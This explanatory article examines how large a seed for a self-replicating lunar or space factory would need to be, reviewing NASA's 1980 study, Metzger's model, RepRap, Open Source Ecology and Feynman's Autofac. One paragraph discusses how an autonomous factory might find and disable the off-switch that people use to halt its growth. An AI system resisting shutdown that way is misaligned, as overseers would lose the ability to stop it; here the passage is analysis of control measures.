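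Both NASA's report and the web draft of Freitas and Zachary's paper misprint the formula for output as P = 100 log₂ N, where N is the number of factories. That formula would give only 900 tons a year for 512 factories. The growth table correctly uses 100 × N.

The team also worked out a "fast exponential" case, in which all the factories cooperate on the next copy. If one factory needs a year to build a copy, two together need half a year and three need a third of a year. The number of factories then grows much like money earning continuous interest, which at a rate of 100 percent multiplies by e, about 2.72, each year instead of doubling. In the table, ten working years produce 12,367 factories, which make 1.24 million tons a year. This is the source of the claim that output could reach a million tons a year in ten years, though on the table's own calendar it would take twenty. After eighteen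 working years, the table shows output of 3.7 billion tons a year, which the team compared to the output of all human industry.

The formula for the fast case, T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, contains an error. It counts the first year as unpacking, so a single factory then finishes the next copy in six months, although a factory working alone needs a year. With a year for unpacking and a full year for the first copy, there would be about 4,550 factories after ten working years, producing 455,000 tons a year. If half-built copies could start helping before they were complete, the upper limit would be about 810,000 tons a year.

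A larger problem is the assumption that the work divides perfectly. With 12,367 factories cooperating, they would have to finish a new 100-ton factory every 42 minutes, which is less time than the team allowed for one round of casting. The factories could keep up that pace by building thousands of copies at once, but each copy would then take longer to finish, and a machine adds nothing to growth until it starts working.

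If three months pass, on average, between the labor that goes into a machine and the machine's first day of use, the yearly growth factor falls from 2.72 to about 2.26. Output after ten working years is then less than a fifth of the 810,000-ton limit. With an average delay of six months, growth is back to roughly doubling each year. The slower of the team's two cases is therefore more sensible to use, and even it assumes that no output goes to replacing worn-out machines.

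Lack of room would not limit growth early on. Two participants in the summer study, Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, argued that identical units packed on a plane can multiply exponentially only until their neighbors surround them, after which growth slows. The team answered that a factory could rearrange its internal transport to keep the inner units supplied. In any case, 12,367 seed-sized factories would fit in a disk about 13 kilometers across.

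Imports would matter much sooner. These growth figures assume full closure. At 80 percent closure, a factory system making 455,000 tons of equipment a year would need about 91,000 tons of parts and materials from Earth that year.

The team also considered how people might stop the growth. The factory's instructions could limit the number of copies, or a radio signal from Earth could cut its main power line. The team concluded that a machine could find and disable such a switch only if it could form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs, and alter its own hardware or instruments. It left open whether these four abilities would be enough. A factory that repaired itself without human help would already need some ability to inspect and alter its own hardware, so making it independent of Earth would also give it part of what it needs to resist being switched off.

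## Why do later estimates of the seed range from tons to thousands of tons?

NASA's team expected its 100-ton seed to start copying itself about a year after landing. Most later designers who proposed seeds under 100 tons dropped that requirement and relied on bootstrapping, vitamins from Earth, or both. Later estimates range from less than 100 kilograms for a spacecraft to hundreds or thousands of tons for a colony's starting mass, but few are for the same kind of seed.

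### A cruder second generation

Four researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center estimated the seed at 12 tons. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) used a spreadsheet to model a lunar industry through six generations of equipment. The journal version came out in 2012, so the data on robots and printers date from about then.

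The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tons, including two tons for the power station. The rest consists of five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The printers make parts, and the robots assemble them.

All of this is good equipment made on Earth, but it can't make equipment as good as itself. Its refinery would produce weak metals that Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys", so parts have to be thicker to carry the same load. In the model, second-generation machines are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. The metals then improve, and from the fourth generation on, machines made on the Moon weigh no more than those from Earth. The researchers compare this to starting with machines of the 1700s and bringing them up to date in a few decades. They think that is possible because engineers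 on Earth already know how to do it.

| Generation | Weight relative to Earth-built machines | Electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Complete machines |
| 2 | 2.5 | None at first, then crude parts such as resistors | Robots and finished boxes of electronics |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% | Chips, and the robots' motors, cameras and sensors |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | Chips, including those that control chip-making machines |
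| 5 | 1 | 99% | The last 1% of the electronics |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | Nothing |

The electronics percentages are targets the authors set, not results of the model. If the industry missed them, the authors would slow its growth to keep imports affordable. The model calculates the weight of later generations by multiplying the weight of the first set. A fourth-generation set, which has to build chip-making machines, therefore weighs no more than the original set, which could not make a resistor. The authors reserve 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of reinforcing metal for dust-free laboratories, but list no weight for the chip-making machines inside.

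Scarce elements are also missing. The first set takes in 20 kilograms of regolith an hour and makes 4 kilograms of parts, an extraction ratio of 5. Freitas and Zachary calculated a ratio of 45 for their 18-element factory.

### Twelve tons over twenty years

Metzger and colleagues assume a new generation every two years and compare two rates of production. If the printers run whenever there is power, the industry needs a total of 41 tons landed from Earth and grows to as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half that rate, it needs only 12 tons from Earth but grows to just 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. They found that half speed was about the slowest rate that still met their goals for survival and growth.

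Growing slowly at first requires fewer launches because machines built before the sixth generation contain imported electronics. An industry that stays small until it can make its own chips imports fewer of them, and it can do most of its growing afterward. Without local electronics, imports would grow exponentially along with the industry.

The mass landed also depends on how fast the robots work. The estimate assumes that a robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine in the early generations and eight weeks in the last. In a fast-growing case, making the robots three times as slow raised the mass landed to about 83 tons, because more robots had to come from Earth early on. Making them three times as fast lowered it to about 12 tons. With slow robots, the industry could instead avoid the extra launches by taking another six to eight years.

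Of the 12 tons, 7.7 arrive in the first set, and the other 4.3 are electronics and robot parts delivered over about 20 years. During that time, people on Earth also operate the machines and design new ones, so nobody could land the 12 tons at once and leave them alone. If contact and deliveries ended after the first landing, the remaining equipment would be a small workshop that could make crude metal parts but no electronics.

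Near the end of the model, when the lunar industry makes at least 99 percent of its own electronics, six spacecraft carry 72 tons of equipment and robots from the Moon to start another industry in the asteroid belt. This shipment is the closest thing in the model to an independent seed. Metzger and colleagues give no parts list for it, but its mass is six times the 12 tons for which their paper is usually cited.

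In the slow case, the mass of equipment on the Moon levels off near 100 tons before rapid growth begins. Metzger and colleagues noticed that this matches NASA's 1980 seed and took it as a sign that 100 tons is the right order of magnitude for an industry on the verge of supporting itself. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because NASA's team had chosen 100 tons as a trial value, and the plateau depends on the masses Metzger's team assigned to their machines and on a production rate they had deliberately lowered.

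The authors call their assessment "very rough" and say they meant it mainly to organize thinking. They left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating it from Earth. Metzger later called the modeling simplistic and warned that it might prove far too simplistic if hardware failed with no astronauts nearby to repair it. He could not say how far off it might be. His later summary puts the fast case at up to 100,000 tons of equipment, whereas the original abstract gives 100,000 as the number of robots.

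### How long a copy takes

An industry's doubling time depends on how much equipment it has to make and how fast it can make it. Metzger and colleagues assume that each of the eight printers makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour. They also assume that a site near a lunar pole, with solar panels that follow the Sun, has power 70 percent of the time. Yearly output is then:

8 printers × 0.5 kg per hour × 8,766 hours × 0.7 ≈ 25 tons

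A crude copy of the whole first set would weigh 7.7 × 2.5, or about 19 tons, so the printers could make one in a little over nine months. Without the power station and the robots, which come from Earth at the start, the copy would weigh about 13 tons and take about six months. That fits the paper's figure of two or fewer new sets a year from each set.

They admit that 0.5 kilograms an hour is a high estimate. Commercial printers of their day made 0.10 to 0.15, which would cut yearly output to 5 to 7 tons. The 19-ton copy would then take two and a half to four years, but they give up to ten years per generation at these speeds, the time a printer making 0.10 kilograms an hour needs to match two years' output at 0.5. They expected failures and the wages of operators on Earth to become a problem over that long a period.

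More printers would help only up to a point, since each one adds to the mass that the industry has to reproduce. Even a set of printers alone could not double until each had printed its own weight. Metzger and colleagues put this at about three months for a 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour and running 70 percent of the time, but those figures give nearly six months. (Three months is about right for their smaller model, which weighs 169 kilograms.) With crude materials the time rises to about 15 months.

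Faster printers alone would not be enough either, because the refinery and the chemical plant for solids together produce 4.15 kilograms of metal and plastic an hour, barely more than the eight printers use. Doubling the printers' speed would require twice the refining capacity and the power to run it.

Small changes in the production rate have large effects because they compound. Cutting the share of time with power from 70 to 40 percent reduces each generation's output by a factor of 1.75, which compounds to a factor of about 16 over five steps from one generation to the next. The loss in the model is similar, at more than tenfold.

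Printers have improved since 2012, though few combine high speed with low weight. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, lists several metal printers on sale between about 2017 and 2020. The times below assume that the printers print steel without stopping.

| Printer | Mass | Output per hour | Time to print its own mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small printer in the lunar model | 169 kg | 0.5 kg | 2 weeks |
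| Large printer in the lunar model | 300 kg | 0.5 kg | 3.5 weeks |
| Desktop Metal | 97 kg | 0.12 kg | 4.5 weeks |
| Metalform750 | 1,100 kg | 0.4–0.9 kg | 7–17 weeks |
| Concept Laser Mlab | 600 kg | 0.01–0.04 kg | 2–9 years |

The Desktop Metal machine comes closest to the model's assumption, but its parts come out as metal powder held together by a binder and still have to go through a furnace. Shubov also lists the much faster Sciaky EBAM 300, which lays down 3 to 9 kilograms an hour. The higher rate is more than twice the combined output of the model's eight printers. Shubov gives no mass for this machine, and its rough parts need machining afterward.

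Ordinary factory machines are much faster for their weight. A 25-ton machine that makes thin steel pipe produces its own mass in two days. Shubov estimates that a typical part would have to pass through about five such machines and assembly robots, and that the whole chain would produce its own mass in 12 to 20 days. But the pipe machine weighs more than three times as much as the whole first lunar set, and it makes only pipe. A seed of a few tons has to rely on slow machines that can make many shapes. Metzger and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the printers make molds and the industry casts most of its parts. They thought casting should easily reach 1 kilogram an hour.

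### Seeds lighter than the first lunar set

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-reproducing colony of small robots in a desert on Earth. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they wanted to remove carbon dioxide from the air and realized that buying the machinery would bankrupt anyone who tried, so the machines would have to make more machines. Freitas and Merkle describe robots 10 to 30 centimeters long, called auxons, that run on a grid of electrified ceramic track. Some dig up topsoil and carry it to ovens, which extract ten common elements at temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Others make parts and solar panels and assemble them. The designers expected the population to double every three to six months.

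Freitas and Merkle list a mass of about 20 kilograms for this system in their comparison of self-copying machines, but a single auxon would be useless without the others, the track and the ovens. Lackner and Wendt did not list the elements in the robots or in the equipment that would make their chips, so they gave no minimum mass for a colony. The desert in their design also has air, which a lunar colony would lack.

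Freitas and Merkle use the same comparison to suggest that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a system 16 times lighter would copy itself twice as fast. They consider the auxon, NASA's factory and Freitas's 443-ton interstellar probe all close to this trend. But by this rule the probe should take only 45 percent longer to copy itself than NASA's factory, and the figures they use are 54 years for the probe and one year for the factory. All three times were also the designers' assumptions or targets, so the rule is little help in predicting how fast a small seed would grow.

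In 2004, Gregory Chirikjian, a robotics researcher at Johns Hopkins University, designed a lunar factory that would start from 5 to 10 tons of equipment. As Freitas and Merkle report, the shipment would contain two robots, a small furnace, molds, mirrors and solar panels. The 5 to 10 tons cover only this starting equipment, not a factory that can copy itself. Operators on Earth would use the equipment to build a factory covering about a square kilometer, including electromagnetic guns for launching cargo. The mobile robots' controls would use relays and vacuum tubes instead of chips, making them bulky but much easier to build from lunar materials.

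*Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* contains a still lower figure of one ton. Ellery used it to show how self-copying could spread the cost of a launch. If landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, a one-ton seed costs $2 billion, but after the seed has made a thousand copies of itself, the cost per kilogram of factory falls to $2,000. He did not derive the ton from a list of equipment, and the calculation would work with any starting mass.

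Designs for small spacecraft reach lower masses by copying only part of the machine. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) examined how much of a probe weighing less than 100 kilograms could be made from material found in space with current or near-term technology. They concluded that such a probe was feasible if it brought its chips and other complex electronics with it. One reason for bringing them was the weight of the equipment needed to make them. A simple metal printer can weigh less than 20 kilograms, but printers for solar cells and electronics weighed more than 100. People on Earth would also handle some of the navigation. In the revised abstract, Borgue and Hein call the probe "partially self-replicating". Its purpose is exploration, so it does not need to build an industry.

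The lightest proposal is a box of standardized parts. Langford, Ghassaei and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 100,000 of them would fit into a 3U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread, and would be enough for more than a hundred small robots that could assemble copies of themselves. Borgue and Hein point out that the design does not consider the use of local resources. As in von Neumann's stockroom, the robots would depend on ready-made parts, and growth would end when those ran out.

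### The case for a much larger minimum

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, thinks all these seeds leave out the most difficult industry, chipmaking. In Centauri Dreams he argued that a modern chip plant uses tens of thousands of specialized inputs, and that shrinking it to fit even a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". He asked whether a seed that received no vitamins would be too heavy to launch.

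Readers replied that an industry could build up from simple tools, as people had done on Earth. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, accepts that this might be possible but says nobody has worked out how many steps it would take, or how much mass, energy and time each would need. People on Earth also had concentrated ores, water and air. One reader suggested that a factory growing by 1 percent a day would double in 70 days. Marinko answered that a factory able to make 99 percent of itself would stop growing when it ran out of imported parts, however fast it had been growing.

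His argument shows that a short list of machines is probably incomplete, but it doesn't give a minimum mass. The tens of thousands of inputs are what a modern plant needs to make advanced chips for the world market. An industry that accepted simpler electronics, as Chirikjian proposed, would need fewer. It would still need hard-wearing tools, furnace linings and insulated wire, and nobody has shown how short the complete list could be.

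Shubov also expects a large operation, although he gives no seed mass. In his "guided" factory, people direct the machines, and the most complicated equipment continues to come from Earth. Astronauts would staff it on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, while operators on Earth would run a lunar version. He expects it to reach several million tons after 10 to 12 doublings. If "several" means three, the factory would weigh about 700 to 2,900 tons when exponential growth began.

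His power figures imply a similar starting mass. He expects 20 to 50 gigawatts after the same number of doublings, so the seed would start with about 5 to 50 megawatts. At the 11 to 16 kilograms per kilowatt that he cites for large nuclear power plants in space, the power station alone would weigh about 80 to 600 tons. Shubov estimates that designing the equipment to shape and assemble parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, and he considers a fully independent factory beyond current technology.

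Dave Dietzler has proposed an "industrial seed" for a lunar settlement. The abstract in the National Space Society's *New in the NSS Space Settlement Journal* describes equipment for producing materials and expanding a base but gives no total mass. According to the abstract, settlers have to plan the actual cargoes to find out how much money they would need.

*SERES*, a recent project by the software developer aniemerg, is trying to compile the missing list. It simulates lunar industry by linking each machine to its parts, each part to its materials and each process to the machines it needs. As of February 2026, its largest demonstration produced a set of 135 machines through 2,787 processes, which took about 908,000 machine-hours. If 135 machines shared that work equally and never stopped, they would need about nine months to copy themselves. The project does not give a total mass for the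 set, and its documentation describes the model as always incomplete. In a separate example, only 20.5 percent of a metal-cutting machine's content comes from local resources.

### Why the figures differ

The table compares the estimates by what each seed has to do for itself.

| Author | Year | Seed mass | Share made locally | Help from Earth | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study | 1980 | 100 tons | 100% intended | Optional control by people | A full parts list |
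| Lackner and Wendt | 1995 | About 20 kg per robot; no colony total | Nearly all intended | Little | Chip plant; elements in the robots |
| Chirikjian | 2004 | 5–10 tons | Nearly all, once the factory is complete | Remote control during construction | Mass of the finished factory |
| Metzger and colleagues | 2012 | 7.7 tons at first; 12–83 tons landed in all | Electronics rise from 0 to 100% | Parts, operators and designers for about 20 years | Mass of chip-making machines; scarce elements |
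| Ellery | 2016 | 1 ton | 100% assumed | Some supervision | Derivation of the mass |
| Langford and colleagues | 2017 | One 3U CubeSat | Assembly only | All parts | Mining and making parts |
| Borgue and Hein | 2020 | Under 100 kg | Part of the probe | Chips and some navigation | Industrial growth |
| Shubov | 2021 | None given; about 700–2,900 tons implied | Almost all parts | Complex machines and human operators | A seed design |
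| Dietzler | Undated | None in the abstract | Materials for building and expansion | Cargo and settlers | Total mass |
| aniemerg | 2026 | None given | Varies by machine | Some imported parts | Total mass; many details |

Most of the spread comes from whether a seed has to make its own electronics and precision parts. The spacecraft designs carry those parts with them, while Metzger and colleagues delay making them for several generations. The estimates also differ in whether they count only the first shipment or everything the industry needs before it can support itself. In Metzger's model, the first shipment is 7.7 tons, and the equipment on the Moon just before rapid growth totals about 100 tons.

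Much of the remaining difference comes from the number of machines. Metzger's first set contains 21 machines, counting the power station, with an average mass of 0.37 tons. At the same average, the 135 machines in the SERES demonstration would weigh about 50 tons. If Marinko is right about the breadth of the supply chain and a closed industry needs 10,000 machines, they would weigh about 3,700 tons. The average could easily be several times too high or too low, but the possible number of machines varies much more.

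Only NASA's team, Lackner and Wendt, and Ellery set out to describe a seed that could grow without regular imports. None of them listed every part the seed would have to make.

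## How close have machines on Earth come to copying themselves?

The lunar designs exist only on paper, but people on Earth have built machines that make some of their own parts, and others that assemble copies of themselves from finished parts. The best documented is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and others began developing at the University of Bath in 2004. It prints objects in layers of melted plastic filament, and it can print many of the parts for another RepRap.

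### Printers that print printers

The first RepRap model, Darwin, produced a working copy in May 2008. According to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), the parent printed all but one of the copy's plastic parts. The copy printed the last one, a belt tensioner, for itself in about 20 minutes.

People supplied the other parts and assembled the machine. The frame was threaded steel rod, and the motors, electronics, belts and fasteners came from shops. The printer also could not make its hot end, the heated assembly that melts the filament, which consisted of brass, PTFE, resistance wire and a temperature sensor. A nozzle printed in the machine's own plastic would have melted in use. Bowyer's team had chosen plastic printing partly with copying in mind. They ruled out laser processes because a printer was unlikely ever to print a laser, and they avoided metal cutting because it needs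 a massive cast base to absorb the forces.

By the team's count, Darwin makes 48 percent of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners account for 73 percent of all the parts, and including them lowers the share to 13 percent. The designers could have removed most of them by gluing the printed parts together. That would have raised the share to nearly 48 percent, but the printer still wouldn't have made any important new parts, and it would have been harder to repair.

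By mass, the share is lower still. A Darwin weighs 14 kilograms and has 1.2 liters of printed parts. Even if these were solid PLA, a common printing plastic, they would weigh only about 1.5 kilograms, or 11 percent of the machine. RepRap builders print the light plastic brackets and buy the heavy steel, whereas plans for lunar industry usually involve making heavy parts locally and sending light ones from Earth.

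The next model, Mendel, had nearly the same volume of printed parts but weighed only 7 kilograms. The printed share therefore rose to 20 percent by mass but stayed at 48 percent by count. Some users replaced the ball bearings with plain ones, which raised the share by count to 57 percent.

Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, expected a redesigned Darwin to make 67 percent of its own parts by count, again excluding fasteners. He thought three more tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could raise that to 94 percent. He expected the machine to make its own motors, cable, heating element and some of its electronics only in the far future.

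Most later printers did not pursue that goal. According to Hackaday's *The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015), self-replication was largely dropped around 2011, when money came into the field. Garth Minette's Snappy was an exception. Its plastic parts snap together with almost no screws, rods or belts. RepRap's page for version 1.1 gives the printed share as 72 percent of parts, or 79 percent with cable chains. RepRap's *Snappy 3* gives the corresponding figures for a later version as 79 and 85 percent. Wikipedia's *RepRap Snappy* gives 73 percent by volume.

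| Printer | What the share measures | Share printed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| Darwin | All parts | 13% |
| Darwin | Mass | At most 11% |
| Mendel | Parts, without fasteners | 48–57% |
| Mendel | Mass | At most 20% |
| Snappy 1.1 | Parts | 72–79% |
| Snappy 3 | Parts | 79–85% |
| Snappy | Volume | 73% |

Since Snappy has so few screws, its 72 percent is best compared with Darwin's 13. That is a real improvement, and a lunar designer could also remove bought parts instead of learning to make them. But cable chains, the strings of printed links that guide the wires, inflate the score from 72 to 79 percent. To do so, they must add about one printed part for every three parts in the rest of the printer, and they replace no motors or chips. Measuring by volume also favors a plastic machine. If Snappy's bought parts are three times as dense as its plastic, 73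 percent by volume is just under half by mass.

Four RepRap machines existed at the start of 2008. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later, including related printers that made RepRap parts but few of their own. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Printing speed didn't limit this growth, since a Mendel could print a set of parts for another in about two and a half days. But the team couldn't tell how many of the machines had come from a RepRap, and the firmest evidence for the total was sales of electronics kits, which no RepRap could make.

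Bowyer's team never aimed for full closure. They wanted a relationship like the one between flowers and bees, in which people assemble the printers and get useful things in return. They argued that a machine on Earth had no reason to be self-sufficient, since nearly all living species depend on others, but accepted that a machine in space would have reason to be. Volunteers achieved RepRap's scores with one manufacturing process and a hardware store nearby, so a small machine designed for closure might do better.

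### Fifty machines for a village

Open Source Ecology, which the physicist Marcin Jakubowski runs from a farm in Missouri, set out to cover many more processes. Its *Global Village Construction Set* describes free blueprints for 50 industrial machines, meant to be enough for a small civilization with modern comforts. They include a tractor, a brick press, a wind turbine, an induction furnace and a mill for circuit boards. No single machine has to copy itself, because the workshop machines could make parts for the others. Jakubowski does not aim for full closure. A 2025 profile by Tiffany Ng, on the website of the trade association FPSA, quotes him as allowing for "exotic imports (coffee, bananas, advanced semiconductors)".

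Jakubowski announced the set in 2008 and at one time expected to finish the preliminary work by 2013. *Tripping Over Our Bootstraps*, an independent assessment (Pasek 2015), found only one of the 50 machines near completion. The project's own chart put four machines above 75 percent complete and thirteen at zero, including the induction furnace and the press forge, which a village would need to melt and shape its own metal. Open Source Ecology now plans to finish at the end of 2028 (*GVCS State of Completion*).

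Counts of the machines built vary widely. An early post by Open Source Ecology lists at least 62 prototypes in four countries, Pasek gives more than 100 in eight countries, and Ng says enthusiasts have built more than 110. But the project's *Replicator's Survey* (2015) recorded only 28 replications, and its status page mentions "dozens". The larger totals probably include prototypes that the project built itself, so the smaller ones are better evidence of how often other people have copied the designs.

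Most of these machines were assembled from purchased parts. Pasek reviewed the design documents and found that the vast majority of the parts came from one large online distributor. Ng describes the use of off-the-shelf parts as deliberate, because they make the machines cheap and easy to repair. A tractor costs about $12,000 to build, a tenth of the price of an average commercial one. The farm also used gasoline and grid electricity, and its residents bought their food at grocery stores.

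Other makers also criticized the project. In a comment on P2P Foundation's *A maker/hacker community's critique of Open Source Ecology*, a volunteer agreed that the project had not documented its problems well enough, but said it had come a long way since 2011. The project ran on hundreds of thousands of dollars and much unpaid labor, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what a large engineering program could do. It does suggest that having a good tractor design brings a village only slightly closer to making the tractor's parts.

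### Robots that assemble robots

Unlike a RepRap, which can make parts but can't assemble them, several laboratory machines can assemble copies of themselves, but only from ready-made parts. The simplest are wooden blocks that Lionel and Roger Penrose designed in the 1950s. When someone shakes the surface they rest on, blocks that are already hooked together cause loose ones to hook together in the same way.

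Later versions were robots. As Jones and colleagues recount, Matthew Moses built one in 2002 from 16 types of snap-fit part. It could have built a copy of itself from a supply of these parts, but its structure was too flexible and it needed outside help. In 2003, a team that included Gregory Chirikjian, who later designed a lunar factory, built a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds with the help of three assembly stations. In 2005, another team built robots out of cubes with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube is cut along a diagonal and its halves can rotate, so a stack can bend like an arm, pick up more cubes and build another stack. The small robots that Langford and colleagues proposed use 13 types of part, which *More Recent Developments* divides into structural, flexible, electronic and moving parts.

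These machines copy themselves, but, as in von Neumann's stockroom, nearly everything that is difficult to make is already in the parts they are given. To make a copy, a stack of cubes only has to place each cube once, and the magnets help line the cubes up. Making one cube from ore would require wire, magnets, a drive mechanism and electronics, along with the mines, furnaces and chip plant needed to produce them. A robot that assembles finished modules makes none of its own parts, so its mass closure is zero no matter how fast it copies itself.

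Robot factories have the same limitation on a larger scale. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used its own robots to help build new ones, and some makers of humanoid robots hope to do the same. But a robot that bolts a motor into another robot hasn't made the motor, and even an assembly line with no human workers could depend on bought bearings, magnets and chips.

The engineer Carl Feynman has proposed a self-copying workshop, but he thinks humanoid robots might still succeed instead. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) describes putting the robots into existing factories, where they would gradually replace the workers who build them. This could eventually give an industry that reproduces itself without people, but it would be about as large as today's industry, which is too large to launch as a seed.

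### From River Rouge to the world economy

Ford's River Rouge plant did much more of its own manufacturing than any robot assembly line. Construction began in 1918 on a site of 1,100 acres, nearly 400 times the floor area of NASA's lunar seed. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines, and built tractors and submarine chasers as well as cars.

The figure of nearly 100 percent parts closure for cars overstates how much of its own rubber Ford supplied, because its plantations in Brazil never produced much. Despite its size, Ford's plant could not have copied itself without the rest of American industry.

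The world economy, the usual proof that closure is possible, is far bigger still. Feynman calls the entire economy the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself. One of his readers, Jackson Wagner, replied that it can't be the smallest, because an economy without pianos, piano factories and piano teachers would work just as well. It could also manage with five models of car instead of a thousand. The world economy therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest closed industry, but not a lower limit.

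Nobody knows how far the trimming could go. Dropping pianos affects little else, but dropping hard carbide cutting tools would slow every workshop that uses them, and the substitutes might need new equipment. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, warns that trying to make the last 1 percent could open more gaps than it closes. He says there is no good theory of the minimum complexity, and that a solution might not exist. One must exist at the scale of the world economy, but his doubt still applies to anything that would fit on a rocket.

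### A machine shop in a one-meter box

Feynman's proposal avoids making the hardest parts by importing them. His "Autofac" is a metal shed a meter across that would weigh about 50 kilograms. Inside are a two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall, a small lathe and milling machine, an oven, and equipment for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal, winding motors and grinding ball bearings. An AI system in a distant data center would run it. People would feed in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about five weeks later the Autofac would have built a copy of itself next door.

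He derives the five-week estimate from the prices of machine tools. After subtracting the cost of the steel, he treats the rest as labor and concludes that one machinist would need about a year to build a copy of a machine shop. A professional machinist agreed. Tools one-fifth the normal size should work five times as fast, because they move at the same speed over shorter distances. Working around the clock makes the shop four times as fast, but clumsiness halves its speed. Multiplying one year by 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

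Wagner thought the seed should be a thousand times larger, to include more efficient equipment. Feynman answered that a full-sized shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, there would be about 50,000 tons of Autofacs but only 100 tons of full-sized shops. The argument for starting small is sound as long as copying time shrinks with size. But Feynman concedes that motors and ovens don't scale down well, and a smaller robot may not be any quicker at working out why a part doesn't fit.

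Steel makes up 92 percent of the Autofac's input by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid 6 percent, and everything else 2 percent. That 2 percent must include the electronics, copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and furnace clay. If only these are imported, the ratio of steel to imports is 46 to 1, but it falls to less than 12 to 1 if lubricant and cutting fluid are imported too. Feynman describes a "starter pack" of all the non-steel items that weighs about a kilogram. By his percentages, the non-steel items in a 60-kilogram package would weigh nearly 5 kilograms, so the one-kilogram figure leaves out the lubricant and cutting fluid.

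Feynman scaled these percentages from the materials used by the whole US economy, not from a parts list, and added that they seemed reasonable for machine tools in a metal box. But much of that economy's steel goes into things like buildings and cars, which need fewer precision parts than a robot workshop. A reader also pointed out that the United States depends on chips from Asia. The 92 percent also doesn't measure closure, because the Autofac only shapes steel that someone else has made, and some of that steel arrives as castings close to their final form.

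Making the steel would make the project much larger. Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic meter at a time, which is about 7 tons, or 140 times the weight of an Autofac. One mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. Foundries melt much smaller batches in induction furnaces, so smaller mills are probably possible, but less efficient.

Feynman's readers mainly objected that weight is the wrong measure. One suggested using the price of the parts or the number of people needed to make them, and Feynman agreed that the vitamins are far more valuable per kilogram than the steel. Another reader listed what a closed version would need beyond a machine shop: circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings, protective coatings, and ways of making hard tools that a lathe can't cut. That reader estimated that even a reliable automated shop for metal parts would take 100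 to 1,000 years of work by top engineers.

Other objections concerned the metalworking. One reader doubted the supply of cutting tools. Feynman replied that the Autofac could use hardened steel and soften, recut and reharden it when it wore out, but the reader pointed out that the steel normally used for this contains uncommon metals. Someone else observed that motor cores consist of many thin plates, which would take far too long to mill one by one. Feynman said the Autofac could roll the sheet, but it would still have to cut the sheet to shape.

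A reader who had worked at a heavily automated factory reported that its machines often ran for more than six hours without help, but people still had to change cutting tools, clear tangled metal shavings and correct bad measurements. The factory's automatic carts had stood unused for more than ten years. Feynman believed a two-armed robot could do these jobs, but he conceded that the whole plan was infeasible without AI close to human-level general intelligence.

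Even if the machines worked perfectly, the imports would become enormous. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. At a kilogram each, their starter packs would weigh a million tons. About half a billion packs, each with its own processors and cameras, would have to arrive in the last five weeks, at roughly four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones.

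Feynman also considered putting the first Autofac on the Moon, but it would have had to make solar cells from the start, with little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen to work with. He chose Baffin Island partly because it has wind, water and iron ore.

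## Could metal, glass and power be produced from lunar and asteroid rock?

An industry off Earth would have to start with rock, rather than the finished steel that Feynman's workshop starts with. Most of a factory's weight is in frames, casings, floors and cables, which can be made of common elements. Oxygen makes up 40 to 45 percent of lunar soil by mass, and silicon about 20 percent. Iron, aluminum and calcium typically make up 7 to 10 percent each, with smaller amounts of magnesium and titanium.

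The composition of lunar soil varies from place to place. *Mineral Processing and Metal Extraction on the Lunar Surface* (Shaw, Humbert and colleagues, 2021) lists soils from nine landing sites. By its figures, Apollo 16's highland soil is about 15 percent aluminum and 3 percent iron, while Luna 24's mare soil is about 6 percent aluminum and 16 percent iron.

Nearly all of this metal is chemically combined with oxygen. Only about half a percent of typical soil is free metallic iron, much of it from meteorites. Acton's *Processing of Metal and Oxygen From Lunar Deposits* recommends starting with this free iron, since magnets could collect it without any chemistry. But most of the grains are about a thousandth of a millimeter across, and many are stuck to glass or rock. Even with perfect recovery, a kilogram of free iron would take 200 kilograms of soil. Breaking down the iron minerals in average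 mare soil would yield a kilogram of iron from less than 8 kilograms of soil.

A metal-rich asteroid would remove the need to separate iron from oxygen, but an excavator can't scoop up solid metal. Iron meteorites, which probably come from such bodies, are mostly iron with 5 to 30 percent nickel. Carbon-rich asteroids have less free metal, but the meteorites that resemble them contain up to several percent carbon, whereas lunar soil averages 124 parts per million. Furnaces designed for the Moon might not work on either kind of asteroid, because there is almost no gravity to make bubbles rise and molten metal sink.

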